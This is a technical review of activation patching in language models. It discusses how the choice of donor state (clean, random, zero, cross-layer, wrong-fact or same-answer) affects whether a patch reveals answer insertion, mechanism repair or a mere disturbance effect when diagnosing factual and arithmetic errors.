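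*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence for both sides. The researchers trained one-layer transformers on invented facts about 4,096 subjects, with up to 16 relations each. In models with enough capacity, each subject's vector was roughly a sum of its attributes, and the MLP selected the one that answered the question. They then froze the trained model, invented new facts, and wrote them into the subject vectors. The model answered many questions about the new facts correctly. This is a very pure case of answer insertion, since the rest of the network had never learned these facts and only had to select among them.

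Selection can also fail in these models. When Ravfogel and colleagues made the vectors too small to hold all the facts, 78% to 84% of the errors gave an attribute of the right subject for the wrong relation. If a large language model gave someone's workplace as their birthplace for this reason, restoring the subject's state would not help, because that state would already contain the correct birthplace. Ravfogel and colleagues have not tested whether pretrained models make errors this way.

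Hernandez and colleagues found failures in GPT-J where the subject's state still held the right answer. They gave the model 11,891 prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", twice before asking for the capital. GPT-J ranked the true answer first in only 2% of cases. Their linear map, applied to the subject's state at its last mention, ranked it first in 54%. In many of these runs, the model had retrieved the fact and something later overrode it. Copying in a clean final state would restore "London" without changing whatever made the model repeat the falsehood.

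The reply is therefore partly right. If a patch at the subject restores the answer, the failing run must still be able to select the right attribute. But the lookup that should have loaded that attribute may be broken, as it was in the toy model.

### Donors for natural failures

In causal tracing, the researcher can restore the subject's representation at a low layer, before the model has retrieved anything. But in a natural failure, the researcher doesn't know which step failed, and the donor run has completed all of them, so its states can already contain the result of the step that went wrong in the failing run.

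The most obvious donor is a paraphrase that the model answers correctly. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) studies cases where the model answers the original question correctly but gets an equivalent wording wrong. It treats these cases as a sign that the model may have the knowledge but can't use it reliably. If the second wording fails to trigger the lookup, a late state patched in from the first would already contain the lookup's result. *Hallucination-R1* uses generated paraphrases, not patching. The closest patching experiment is Akarlar's, which took its donor states from the first word of a correct answer.

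Another option is to ask the question in a language the model handles better. *Can you map it to English?* (2025) copies states from an English run into a failing run on the same item in another language, at the same layer. If the failing run then gives the correct answer, it may have lacked a good representation of the question. But if the model has already found the answer in the English run, the copied states can contain that too. To address this, the paper adds a control with unrelated English prompts that have the same correct answer.

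For comparison, *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) changes only the prompt. It replaces the subject's name with its English equivalent or adds the English name in brackets, so a Japanese question about the capital of France contains the word "France". This identifies the subject without stating its capital, so the model must still recall "Paris". An improvement from this change is therefore better evidence that the model had trouble recognising the subject than an improvement from patching in a late English state would be.

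Some donor prompts contain the answer. Lu and colleagues built their translation vector from prompts that ask the model to translate the correct English answers to their factual questions, such as "mammal" into Spanish. They averaged the states over all relations and languages, so no single answer should dominate the vector. They also subtracted the average state on the factual questions, which should remove some of the content the two sets of prompts share. The removal is probably incomplete, because the translation prompts always supplied the English answer, while the model often failed to find it on the factual questions.

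*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) uses a donor prompt that states a constraint the failing prompt leaves implicit, one that should steer the model away from a tempting shortcut. The paper copies the donor's last-token state into the failing run and measures how far the model's preference moves from the shortcut to the correct choice. A patch succeeds if it raises the log-probability gap by more than 1 where the constraint applies and changes it by no more than 1 in a version of the prompt without the constraint. The second condition is useful because a donor state that only encoded the correct choice would probably shift the preference in both versions.

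*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) also uses donor states from step-by-step reasoning, which carry a similar risk. The answer, or most of what determines it, may appear in the reasoning well before the end, and any later state can draw on that text. A researcher could limit this risk by using only states from before the answer first appears, although the model may have worked it out internally by then.

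Sometimes no other prompt can supply suitable donor states. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) studies models trained on conflicting biographies of the same person. A prompt about a different person introduces irrelevant differences, while a very similar prompt may trigger the same conflict. The paper therefore takes its donor states from a second model without the conflict, running on the same prompt. This removes the mismatch between prompts, but the second model has recalled the biography correctly, so its later states may contain the answer.

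### Where a signal takes effect and where it originates

According to *Weight Patching*, activation patching finds places where a signal affects the output, but those places may only collect or amplify a signal that other parts of the model produced. The paper adds an intervention on the weights to look for those parts.

The paper compares a base model with a version trained to follow instructions. In activation patching, the base model receives a component's output from the trained model. In weight patching, it receives the component's weights instead, and the component computes its output from the base model's own internal state. The paper scores both methods by how much they move the base model's state towards a direction associated with following the instruction.

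In Llama-3.2-3B, on a task that requires an answer in capital letters, activation patching tended to select attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching tended to select MLP neurons in the early layers. Disabling a few of the selected heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them alone recovered little of it. Disabling the selected early neurons reduced performance more, and restoring them recovered substantially more. The paper concludes that the early neurons are likely sources of the signal and that the heads gather it and pass it on. On average across six tasks, about 35% of the neurons found to supply the 20 highest-ranked heads were among those that weight patching had selected.

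For a factual error, the place where "Seattle" influences the output is likewise distinct from the place where the model should have retrieved it. In the toy model, the answer originates in the lookup matrix and takes effect in the final state. Copying the healthy matrix into the damaged model would correct its answers to every later question about the Space Needle, whereas copying the final state corrects only the patched run.

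The method has not yet been shown to find the source of a factual error. *Weight Patching* tests instruction following, and the sources it identifies depend on which two models are compared. Applying the method to facts would require two closely related models, only one of which recalls the fact correctly, such as the clean and conflicted models in *Where Knowledge Collides*. Even then, transplanting one component might not be enough, since Hochman and colleagues found that most facts need several layers of processing.

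## The case that any disturbance would do: random and unrelated donors

A patch puts a new state into the failing run and deletes the one that was there. If the deleted state was pushing the model towards a wrong answer, removing it may be enough to restore the right answer, whatever the new state contains.

Suppose a prompt repeats the falsehood that England's capital is Oslo. The model's stored knowledge gives "London" a logit of 3 and "Oslo" a logit of 0, but a late attention layer copies from the prompt and adds 5 to "Oslo", so the model answers "Oslo". If a patch replaces the late layer's contribution with noise that favours neither city, "London" wins by 3 to 0. The patch did not repair the lookup, which was never broken, and the noise cannot have supplied the answer. A researcher who had used a clean donor would be right that the late layer caused the error, but wrong to credit the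 clean state's content with the recovery.

### When removing something is enough

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave language models classification tasks preceded by solved examples whose labels were either correct or consistently wrong. They zeroed the late layers, so the model had to answer from its middle-layer state. For GPT-J, this raised average accuracy across 14 datasets from 37.4% to 47.7% after wrongly labelled examples, while accuracy after correctly labelled ones fell only from 65.5% to 64.0%. Zeroing inserts nothing, so the extra correct answers must have come from what the model had already computed.

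The gain depended on which components were zeroed. Zeroing only the late attention heads worked about as well as zeroing the whole layers, but zeroing only the late MLPs left accuracy at 38.0%. Some of the late heads seem to copy false labels from the examples. In GPT-NeoX, a larger model, zeroing the late layers gained less than one point. A disturbance can therefore restore the right answer, but it has to affect the components that produce the wrong one.

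*Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) reports that when a prompt includes a false statement, the model reaches the true answer more by suppressing the false word than by promoting the true one. A patch that happened to weaken the false word could have the same effect.

Models can also compensate for damage. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) describe an attention head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the score of a word if earlier layers predict it and it appears earlier in the text. They link this head to self-repair, in which later parts of a model make up for a component that researchers have removed.

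*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) studies models that answer correctly even though words in the prompt are missing, replaced or misspelled. A probe on the first layer's state predicted which corrupted prompts would lead to failure, with an average score of 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some failing runs are probably much closer to recovery than others, so a patch with no relevant content might be enough to make the closest ones succeed.

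### What each donor rules out

Researchers test for a disturbance effect by repeating a successful patch at the same place with a donor state that lacks some of what the clean state contained.

| Donor | What it contains | What it suggests if it works as well as the clean donor |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Noise, usually scaled to match clean states | The clean state's content was not needed |
| Zero | Nothing | Deleting the failing state was enough |
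| Cross-layer | A clean state from a different layer | The state did not have to come from the matching stage of processing |
| Unrelated | A real state from a prompt with a different subject, question and answer | The donor did not have to supply this answer |

An unrelated donor may still share something useful with the clean donor, such as the task format. If a patch from an unrelated donor succeeds, it is unlikely to have inserted the answer, but it may have repaired the model's general representation of the task. A random donor carries no such information, so its success is evidence against both insertion and repair.

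*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses a donor prompt that follows the same rule as the failing prompt but contains different words. Any recovery must therefore come from content that does not depend on the particular words. The paper also patches randomly chosen attention heads to check whether the location of the patch matters.

A failed control is harder to interpret than a successful one. Noise may destroy something the model needed to recover, so a failed noise control does not prove that the clean state's content was responsible for the recovery. Random and zero states are also unlike anything the model normally produces. According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), many kinds of intervention push internal states outside their natural range. This can be harmless, but it can also activate circuits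 that ordinary inputs do not.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can detect the harmful cases. They gave four language models hidden pathways that stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt but could switch on when an intervention pushed later layers outside their usual range. They then turned the pathways off to see which successful interventions had depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard measures of how unnatural the patched state looked were worse than chance at identifying these successes. A natural-looking donor state therefore doesn't guarantee that the model reached the answer by its usual route.

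It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on individual units working outside their usual range. On a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes relied on such units, but only for an optimised intervention that Liu and Chen barred from using the genuine signal. They did not test random or zero donors.

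### Arithmetic under misleading prompts

*Selection-Aware Diagnostics for Chain-of-Thought Answer Hijacking* (Tai, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of donors. Tai gave two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B, school-level arithmetic problems along with text that led them to a wrong final answer. The text was a distracting riddle in the "puzzle" version and a set of wrongly solved examples in the "few-shot" version. Tai kept only the problems that a model solved without the misleading text and got wrong with it.

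The patch replaced the state at one layer while the model generated the first token of its solution. The donor state was the state from the same problem without the misleading text, random noise with the same spread of values as clean states, a vector of zeros, or a clean state at half the depth. The model then wrote the rest of its solution without further intervention. Decoding was greedy, so without a patch the model would have answered every one of these problems wrong again.

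| Model and prompt | Clean | Random | Zero | Cross-layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3, puzzle | 45% | 42% | 31% | 50% |
| Qwen, puzzle | 40% | 42% | 20% | 25% |
| Llama3, few-shot | 70% | 52% | 52% | 12% |

On the puzzle prompts, noise restored the correct answer about as often as the clean state did. The noise contained nothing about the problem, so the model must have solved it from the text it could still read. Plausibly, the patch changed how the solution began, and this changed the steps that followed. The clean donor might have worked in the same way.

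On the few-shot prompts, the clean donor's recovery rate was 18 percentage points higher than that of noise, with a 95% interval starting at 8 points, so the content of the clean state probably helped. But noise still recovered 52% of the problems, about three quarters as many as the clean donor.

The other two donors show that "any disturbance" is too strong. In Qwen, a zero state worked only half as often as noise, so deleting the old state was usually not enough. On Llama3's few-shot prompts, a clean state from the wrong layer recovered 12%, far fewer than noise did. On Llama3's puzzle prompts, the same donor was the best of the four. Tai suggests that it worked because its source, layer 7, was inside the band of layers where patches are effective, but in Tai's own sweep with clean donors, that band covered only layers 12 to 14.

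Tai's other runs showed a broadly similar pattern. On 60 puzzle problems, Llama3 recovered 38% with clean donors, 47% with noise, 33% with zeros and 57% with cross-layer donors. The interval for the clean donor's advantage over noise ran from −21.7 to +5.0 points, so a large advantage is unlikely. On 30 few-shot problems, clean donors recovered 63% and noise 23%, a much larger gap than in the table. On harder mathematics problems, Qwen recovered 28% with clean donors, 24% with noise, 18% with zeros and 22% with cross-layer donors.

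Noise can also reproduce the layer pattern that researchers often treat as evidence of where a mechanism is. Tai tried six layers of Qwen on 15 few-shot problems. Clean donors worked best at layer 16, recovering 40% of the problems, and worst at layer 2, recovering 7%. Noise also worked best at layer 16 (73%) and worst at layer 2 (20%). The peak at layer 16 shows that the failing run was easy to disrupt there, which is not evidence that the clean state at that layer held anything special.

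### Donors from other problems

Tai also patched clean states from unrelated arithmetic problems into Qwen's failing runs on puzzle prompts. This recovered 13 of 30 problems (43%), compared with 18 of 30 (60%) for clean states from the same problem. At a layer in the middle of the network, the rates were 20% for unrelated donors and 13% for same-problem donors, so recovery still depended on where the patch was applied.

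In another test, Tai reused the clean state from one problem on 31 others. This recovered 17 of them (55%), compared with 19 (61%) for the matching clean states, 12 (39%) for noise and 5 (16%) for zeros. The reused state cannot have contained the answers to all 17 problems.

The donors all came from ordinary arithmetic prompts without misleading text, so they may have restored a general state of solving an arithmetic problem, which would be a form of repair. The fixed donor's lead over noise is consistent with this explanation, but with only 31 problems, the intervals overlap widely.

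Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, found that patches can carry this kind of broad context. Quirke copied the state of an attention head in Qwen from a prompt about adding times into one about subtracting them. This raised the log-probability of the donor prompt's answer by 1.209, but a control donor that involved no change of operation raised it by 1.338. Quirke concluded that the patch had moved general information about the prompt, not the operation. Yet restoring the same head's own clean state within a prompt repaired 82% of the damage from disabling a set of heads that included it.

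### Why clean donors cannot settle the question

Tai also proved that recovery with clean donors cannot by itself reveal how much the clean state's content mattered. The quantity of interest is the clean donor's advantage over noise at a chosen layer:

D = (recovery with a clean donor) − (recovery with a random donor)

The argument runs as follows, with invented numbers.

1. Suppose that clean donors recover 40% of problems at the chosen layer, and that a researcher has tested no other donors.
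2. In one possible world, noise would also recover 40%, so D is 0. In another, noise would recover nothing, so D is 40 points.
3. Let the clean donors behave identically in both worlds, on every problem and at every layer.
4. An experiment that uses only clean donors then produces the same data in both worlds.
5. Any method of estimating D from these data must give the same result in both, so it cannot be right in both.

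The researcher also has to run the experiment with a random donor, because the current measurements would be the same under either explanation. Testing more problems or sweeping over layers more finely would not change that.

Tai therefore recommends choosing one layer first and then comparing donors only at that layer. The number of trials needed is proportional to log(1/α)/Δ², where Δ is the gap to be detected and α is the accepted error rate. Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many trials.

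A gap close to zero is also ambiguous, because clean donors and noise could recover the same share of problems but succeed on different ones, for different reasons. Reporting the overlap between the two sets of recovered problems would help check this.

### Limits of the arithmetic results

Tai's intervals are wide, and overlapping intervals do not show that two donors are equally effective. Tai treats 25 percentage points as the smallest advantage that would matter in practice, so smaller real differences could remain. Two of the three settings in the table used only one random seed, and the models ran at reduced numerical precision. The clean donor's success rate was also unstable. For Qwen's puzzle prompts, the same patch recovered 60% of 30 problems in the sweep that selected the layer, 47% of 100 in a later run, and only 1 of 20 in a small diagnostic test.

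Arithmetic under misleading prompts is also an especially favourable case for the disturbance reading, because Tai's selection rule guarantees that the model can solve each problem and the prompt pulls it towards a wrong answer. When a model simply fails to retrieve a fact, there may be no strong wrong answer to suppress and no right answer ranked just below it. For natural failures, it would therefore be useful to check how highly the model ranks the right answer before the patch, since a disturbance is unlikely to bring it to the top from far down the list.

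### A weaker wrong answer may not be enough

*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) provides evidence against the disturbance reading. Wang gave five small models prompts that redefined a familiar word as its opposite. In one item, "small" means "big", and the model has to give a synonym of "small". The right answer is "big", but the usual meaning of "small" favours "tiny". The clean prompt replaced "small" with a neutral word, which removed the conflict.

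Copying clean states at three positions (the defined word, its new meaning and the later question) restored almost all of the right answer's lost lead, with average recoveries between 0.92 and 1.06. When Wang took all three states from a different item, average recovery ranged from −0.58 to −4.16, so patching from these donors left the right answer further behind than not patching.

In Gemma-2-2B, the mismatched donors lowered the wrong answer's logit by 5.81, compared with 3.72 for the matching donors. But they also lowered the right answer's logit by 7.95, while the matching donors left it almost unchanged. A researcher who measured only the wrong answer's logit would have judged the mismatched patch more successful.

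Unlike in factual recall, the right answer in this task appears in the prompt, at one of the patched positions, so a mismatched donor overwrites the information the model needs. A fact stored in the model's weights might survive a similar disturbance. Wang also notes that the mismatched donors usually held a different answer word, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of losing the right word from the effect of losing its link to the redefined word.

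Tai's data also suggest that weakening the wrong answer is not always what restores the right one, though the evidence is weak because the test covered only eight of Qwen's puzzle problems. Patches that cut the wrong answer's lead more were no more likely to produce a correct solution (correlation −0.13).

### Controls for hallucinated answers

Akarlar compared donors on errors that a small model made without a corrupted input. When sampled repeatedly, the model gave both correct and false answers to the same prompt. Akarlar copied states into the false runs from a correct run of the same prompt, a correct run of a different prompt, or another false run of the same prompt. Each patched condition used eight prompts.

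| Donor | Corrected | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct run, same prompt | 8 of 24 | 33.3% | 18.0–53.3% |
| Correct run, different prompt | 6 of 48 | 12.5% | 5.9–24.7% |
| Another false run, same prompt | 3 of 24 | 12.5% | 4.3–31.0% |
| No patch, sampled again | 5 of 48 | 10.4% | 4.5–22.2% |

The two control donors corrected hardly more answers than sampling again. If any disturbance were enough, they should have worked about as well as the matched donor. The result suggests that the content of the matched state mattered, and it is the opposite of Tai's result for puzzle prompts.

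The statistical support is weak. Fisher's exact test, which is suited to small counts, gives p = 0.025 when the matched donor is compared with no patch and p = 0.056 when it is compared with the donor from a different prompt. Akarlar reports no test comparing it with the other false run, but the counts give p ≈ 0.17.

The 33.3% is also the best result from 28 layers, which averaged 16.0%. If every layer had a true success rate of 16% and the trials were independent, the best layer would reach 8 of 24 by chance more than half the time. Akarlar acknowledges that the search over layers was exploratory. The paper reports the 33.3% at layer 24 in the sweep but at layer 20 in the comparison with the controls, and other measurements at layer 20 gave 12.5%, 20.8% and 29.2%.

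The unpatched rate of 10.4% may be too low a baseline. In Akarlar's full results, the 27 prompts with mixed answers produced a correct one in about 32% of ordinary samples, almost the same as the best patch. The eight prompts in the patching experiment may have been harder than average, but even the eight hardest of the 27 averaged about 16%. The same results complicate Akarlar's finding that corrupting a correct run is easier than correcting a false one. The model gave a false answer in about 55% of ordinary samples, so a patch that only made it draw a new answer would also corrupt more runs than it corrected.

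Patching from a donor in another false run is probably a weaker disturbance than it appears. At the step where Akarlar patched, the state depends only on the prompt and the first sampled token. If two false runs both began with "Yangon" when asked for the capital of Myanmar, their states were identical and the patch changed nothing. Akarlar does not report how often this happened.

The timing also means answer insertion can't be ruled out, because the matched donor state came from the first word of a correct answer, such as "Naypyidaw" for the Myanmar prompt. The donor from a different prompt normally came from a run with a different answer, and the other false run did not produce a correct answer. The matched state was therefore the only donor likely to hold the right answer, and the only one from a successful attempt at the question. Akarlar did not test this explanation, which is an inference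 from the method. It also does not apply equally to every prompt, because nearly half of the 27 prompts contained a false premise, and a correct response to those could begin with an ordinary word such as "it".

Another of Akarlar's results fits the insertion reading. At layer 20, patching a single step corrected 12.5% of the false runs, and patching four consecutive steps corrected 33.3%. Each extra step copies in a state from later in a correct answer, which could explain the increase. Akarlar instead interprets it as evidence that a false answer is a stable state that takes sustained intervention to leave. Telling these explanations apart would require a donor that contains the right answer but comes from a different question.

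## Whether the output follows the donor: wrong-fact and same-answer patches

A patch from a clean donor might insert the correct answer or let the model retrieve it. Both produce the same word, so researchers can't tell from the output which happened. They can distinguish the two by choosing other donors. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, the donor prompt determines which piece of information a patch tests. A donor can share the subject, the question or the answer with the failing prompt and differ in the rest.

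### Three donors for one error

Consider a hypothetical model that completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney" instead of "Canberra". A researcher has found a place where a clean donor state restores "Canberra". The researcher now repeats the patch there with states from three other prompts, all of which the model completes correctly:

- "The capital of Canada is" provides a wrong-fact donor, with the answer "Ottawa".
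- "The currency of Australia is" provides a same-subject donor, with the answer "dollar".
- "Lake Burley Griffin is in the city of" provides a same-answer donor, because that lake is in Canberra.

| Reading | Capital of Canada | Currency of Australia | Lake Burley Griffin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer insertion | Ottawa | dollar | Canberra |
| Mechanism repair: the patch supplies the subject | Ottawa | Canberra | No clear prediction |
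| Mechanism repair: the patch supplies the question | Canberra | dollar | No clear prediction |
| Disturbance effect | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra |

If a wrong-fact donor changes the output to "Ottawa", the patch may have copied that word, or it may have replaced Australia with Canada, after which the model looked up Canada's capital. The same-subject donor distinguishes these explanations. The output should be "dollar" if the patch copies answers, and "Canberra" if the patch supplies the subject and the model then answers the question in its own prompt.

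If the wrong-fact donor restores "Canberra", insertion is unlikely, because a run that ended in "Ottawa" probably didn't compute Australia's capital. The patch may have corrected how the model interpreted the question. For example, the failing run may have treated "capital" as closer to "largest city", which would explain "Sydney". But the patch may instead have suppressed "Sydney" just by disturbing the run, so the researcher still needs to test noise and unrelated donors to rule that out.

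The same-answer donor tests for insertion more directly, since the lake prompt neither mentions Australia nor asks for a capital. But the model may associate the lake with Australia, so the lake state might supply the right subject. A useful comparison is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", which asks the same question as the lake prompt but has a different answer. If the Eiffel Tower state restores "Canberra" as often as the lake state does, the lake state probably didn't work by supplying the word "Canberra".

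Tests with these donors can't distinguish a patch that copies the answer from one that carries the donor's whole question, including its subject. Given the whole question, the model can look up the answer itself and will still produce "Ottawa", "dollar" and "Canberra". Separating the two cases takes another kind of test, such as freezing the later MLPs, as Meng and colleagues did.

The same-subject test can also fail because of word order. In a left-to-right model, "Australia's capital is" and "Australia's currency is" produce identical states at "Australia", so copying one state over the other changes nothing. The donor prompt needs different words before the name, but then the state at the name may already reflect the question about currency.

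### Keeping the possible answers apart

*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) transplants an internal state from a donor run into a receiving run. The receiving run might copy the donor's answer, or it might combine the donor's state with its own information and compute a new answer. A donor can't distinguish these outcomes if both would produce the same word. When the two answers differed from each other and from the unpatched output, the main models copied the donor's answer in only 12 of 1,994 cases and gave the newly computed answer in 1,969.

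With standard donors, whose answer matches the newly computed one, the same transplant appeared to follow the donor in 316 to 380 of 512 cases per run. A researcher who used only these donors could easily have concluded that the patch copies the donor's answer, when it almost never does. The paper also scores copying against the donor run's output rather than the correct answer. In the hypothetical example, if the donor run gave Canada's capital as "Toronto", a copied answer would also be "Toronto", and a researcher looking only for "Ottawa" would miss it.

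The Canada prompt has the same weakness as the standard donors, because copying the answer and looking up the new subject's capital both lead to "Ottawa". A donor that differs from the failing prompt in both subject and question avoids this. Suppose the researcher patches from "The currency of Japan is" into "The capital of Australia is":

| Output | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| yen | The patch copied the answer or carried the whole question |
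| Tokyo | The patch carried Japan, and the model looked up its capital |
| dollar | The patch carried the question about currency, and the model applied it to Australia |
| Canberra | The patch disturbed the wrong answer or repaired something that does not depend on the subject or question |
| Sydney | The patch carried nothing that affected the answer |

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) patches between separately trained models of different languages. It takes the state at a country's name in one model, projects it to fit the other, and copies it into a prompt about a different country's capital. For each pair of languages, it tests 870 pairs of facts and counts a success whenever the probability of the donor's capital rises. This is a reasonable test of whether information about the country crosses between models, but because both prompts ask for a capital, a success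 could mean either that the patch copied the capital or that the receiving model looked it up. The measure also counts increases too small to change the model's answer.

*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* uses a stronger design, patching between languages with both wrong-fact and same-subject donors. Its wrong-fact tests cover roughly 800 to 970 pairs for each model and language pair. It also tracks the language of the answer, which gives another way to tell copying from retrieval. If a Spanish donor about England makes an English prompt produce "Londres", the patch may have copied the word, but if the output is "London", later layers must at least have converted the answer into English.

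Even when the output follows the donor, the patched site may not be where the model normally handles the fact. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) takes pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" and searches for a single direction in an MLP's activations. Copying only the donor's value along that direction could change the answer to the donor's, but only by activating a dormant pathway. The paper warns that such a patch can mislead researchers about where the model stores the fact. Copying a complete state requires no such search, so it is less prone to this problem.

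### Swapped-subject corruption

Some common patching experiments already use a wrong-fact donor, although researchers don't usually call it that. For example, Zhang and Nanda recommend a subject swap, which patches a state from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into "The Colosseum is in". They require the two subjects to have the same number of tokens so that the positions line up.

In this design, "recovery" means that the model places the Colosseum in Paris, because the patch has moved the output towards the donor's answer, which is wrong for the prompt. A high score shows that the patched state carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. As with the Canada donor, that information could be the landmark's identity or its city.

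Suppose the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 after the patch. The recovery is then (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. The patch could produce this change by raising the "Paris" logit by 6, lowering the "Rome" logit by 6, or some combination of the two.

In a natural failure, at least three words matter, and a score based on two of them can mislead. Suppose a wrong-fact patch in the Australian example changes the logits like this:

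| | Sydney | Canberra | Ottawa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| After the patch | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The model now answers "Canberra", and the logit of "Ottawa" has not changed. The logit difference between "Ottawa" and "Sydney" rises from −5 to −1 only because the logit of "Sydney" has fallen, so the rise does not show that the output has moved towards the donor.

Wang found a similar pattern in real models, using the task in which a prompt redefines a word as its opposite. Wang took only the state at the word's new meaning from another item and kept the other two patched states matched to the current item. The wrong answer's logit fell at least as far as it did with a fully matched patch, but the right answer's fell by a further 6.3 to 15.1, depending on the model. Changing that one state reduced the right answer's lead almost as much as taking all three states from another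 item. The state at the new meaning therefore held something specific to the item. A donor from an item with the same answer but a different redefined word could show whether this was the answer word or its link to the redefined word.

Swapping subjects still has an advantage over adding noise, because both runs process ordinary text. In a task about choosing the right name in a sentence, Zhang and Nanda restored one group of attention heads that later heads depend on. This recovered the full logit difference when they corrupted the prompt by swapping names (1.04), but only half of it when they used noise (0.49). Their factual dataset contains only 145 pairs of prompts, and GPT-2 XL answers just 49% of these prompts correctly, so many of its "clean" runs don't end in the right answer.

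### How the layer determines what the patch carries

A patch at the last position can carry either nothing useful, the donor's question, or the donor's finished answer, depending on the layer. Variengien and Winsor (2023) showed this in *Look Before You Leap* for tasks in which a model retrieves an item from a text or from memory. In a typical task, a short story mentions a city, a character's name and an occupation, and the prompt asks for one of them.

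They took two prompts with independently chosen stories and questions and copied the residual-stream state at the last position from one into the other. They repeated this at every layer. The table gives their results for Pythia-2.8B and what the same pattern would look like for a patch from "The capital of Canada is" into "The currency of Australia is".

| Patched layer | Output | Hypothetical equivalent |
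|---|---|---|
| Before 13 | The receiving prompt's own answer | dollar |
| 15 and 16 | The donor's question, answered from the receiving prompt's story | Canberra |
| After 27 | The donor's answer | Ottawa |

With patches at layers 15 and 16, the model answered the donor's question about the recipient's story as accurately as it normally answers questions. Variengien and Winsor call this request-patching. The donor's prompt contained a different story, so its state generally could not have supplied the answer.

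They tested 18 models, with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, and kept the 106 combinations of model and task in which the model was reliably accurate. In 98 of these, the patched model gave the answer to the donor's question at least 70% of the probability it normally gives a correct answer. These figures use the best layer for each combination, so they show that a suitable layer usually exists, but not that the same layer works everywhere. Request-patching also worked when the donor prompt put the question before the story and the receiving prompt put it after. The patched state therefore seems to represent the question's meaning, not just its wording.

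Most of these tasks involve copying a word from the prompt, but two require factual recall. One has three questions about each of 94 countries, and the other has three about each of 243 well-known people. Variengien and Winsor built these datasets because many questions in CounterFact make sense for only some subjects. A patch could therefore combine a subject with a question that has no answer, such as a person's capital city. In an appendix, they report that patching at intermediate layers transferred the donor's question but left the subject unchanged. This agrees with Geva and colleagues' finding that the last position receives information about the question before information about the subject.

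They also checked whether the later layers worked normally after the patch. In Pythia-2.8B, they patched from prompts that asked for a character's name into prompts that asked for the season, then compared the result with ordinary prompts that asked for the name in the same stories. The average direct contribution of the important attention heads was 11% lower than in the ordinary prompts, and the MLPs' contribution was 5% higher. The model therefore seems to have retrieved the name in roughly its usual way, although this check covered only one model and one pair of questions.

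A researcher could use this pattern to choose a layer for diagnosing the Sydney error. Before patching a clean state into the last position, the researcher would patch in the state from "The capital of Canada is" at each layer. At layers where the output becomes "Ottawa", a clean donor would probably produce "Canberra" regardless of what had gone wrong earlier, so a successful clean patch there would be weak evidence about the cause.

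### Wrong-fact donors that restore the right answer

Variengien and Winsor also used request-patching to correct errors. They added distracting text to the stories, which led models to name the wrong city, then patched from a single donor prompt with a different story and no distracting text. The donor's answer was never a possible answer to the failing prompts. On the distraction that most affected each model, accuracy rose from 0% to 70.5% in Pythia-410M and from 15.5% to 97.5% in Pythia-12B. The donor could not have supplied these correct answers, so the models must have retrieved them from the stories.

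This is strong evidence against insertion, but the experiment had no noise donor, so a disturbance effect is still possible. The reverse patch is some evidence against a disturbance effect. Copying states from the distracted runs into the donor prompt changed its answer in 39% of cases for Pythia-410M and 81.5% for Pythia-12B, while states from undistracted runs changed it in only 13% and 4%. The distracted states therefore seem to have represented the wrong request, and replacing them with states that represent the right one would count as mechanism repair.

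Few comparable experiments cover factual errors. In one, Akarlar used donors from correct runs on other prompts, which corrected hardly more answers than sampling again. Most other wrong-fact donors come from studies of facts the model already recalls correctly, where there is no error to repair.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) ran the most direct test in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*. They fine-tuned Pythia-410M on invented facts, all written as statements such as "The capital of X is Y". The model could then complete "The capital of X is" but failed every time on "- Capital of X:". They copied the state at the end of a statement-style prompt into the end of the failing prompt and kept it there while the model wrote its answer. The table shows how often this produced the right capital.

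| Donor prompt | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of the same country | 96.3% | 77.9% |
| Capital of a different country | 95.1% | 70.1% |
| Question about currency | 94.6% | 75.7% |
| Question about population | 92.8% | 73.5% |
| "The weather today is" | 73.4% | 1.8% |
| Noise | 0% | 0% |

A donor from a different country worked almost as well as one from the same country. Because the different-country donor had a different answer, the patch could not have inserted the right one. The donors about currency and population also restored the capital, so the patch did not specify which attribute to retrieve either. It seems to have supplied something more general that made the model complete the prompt with a fact.

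At layer 4, much of this effect comes from the last word of the donor prompt. Patching at the first layer is equivalent to replacing the colon with "is", and making that change in the prompt restored 94.8% of the answers. By layer 6, the weather prompt no longer helped, even though it also ends in "is", so the useful state must by then have depended on more than the last word. The same-country donor's lead had also grown to eight points, so there may be a small effect specific to the fact.

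Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 60.3% of these prompts correctly without a patch and none with noise, so the noise evidently prevented answers the model would otherwise have given. This makes the failure of noise less informative than it looks. The weather donor at layer 6 is a better control for disturbance because it is an ordinary state from the same model.

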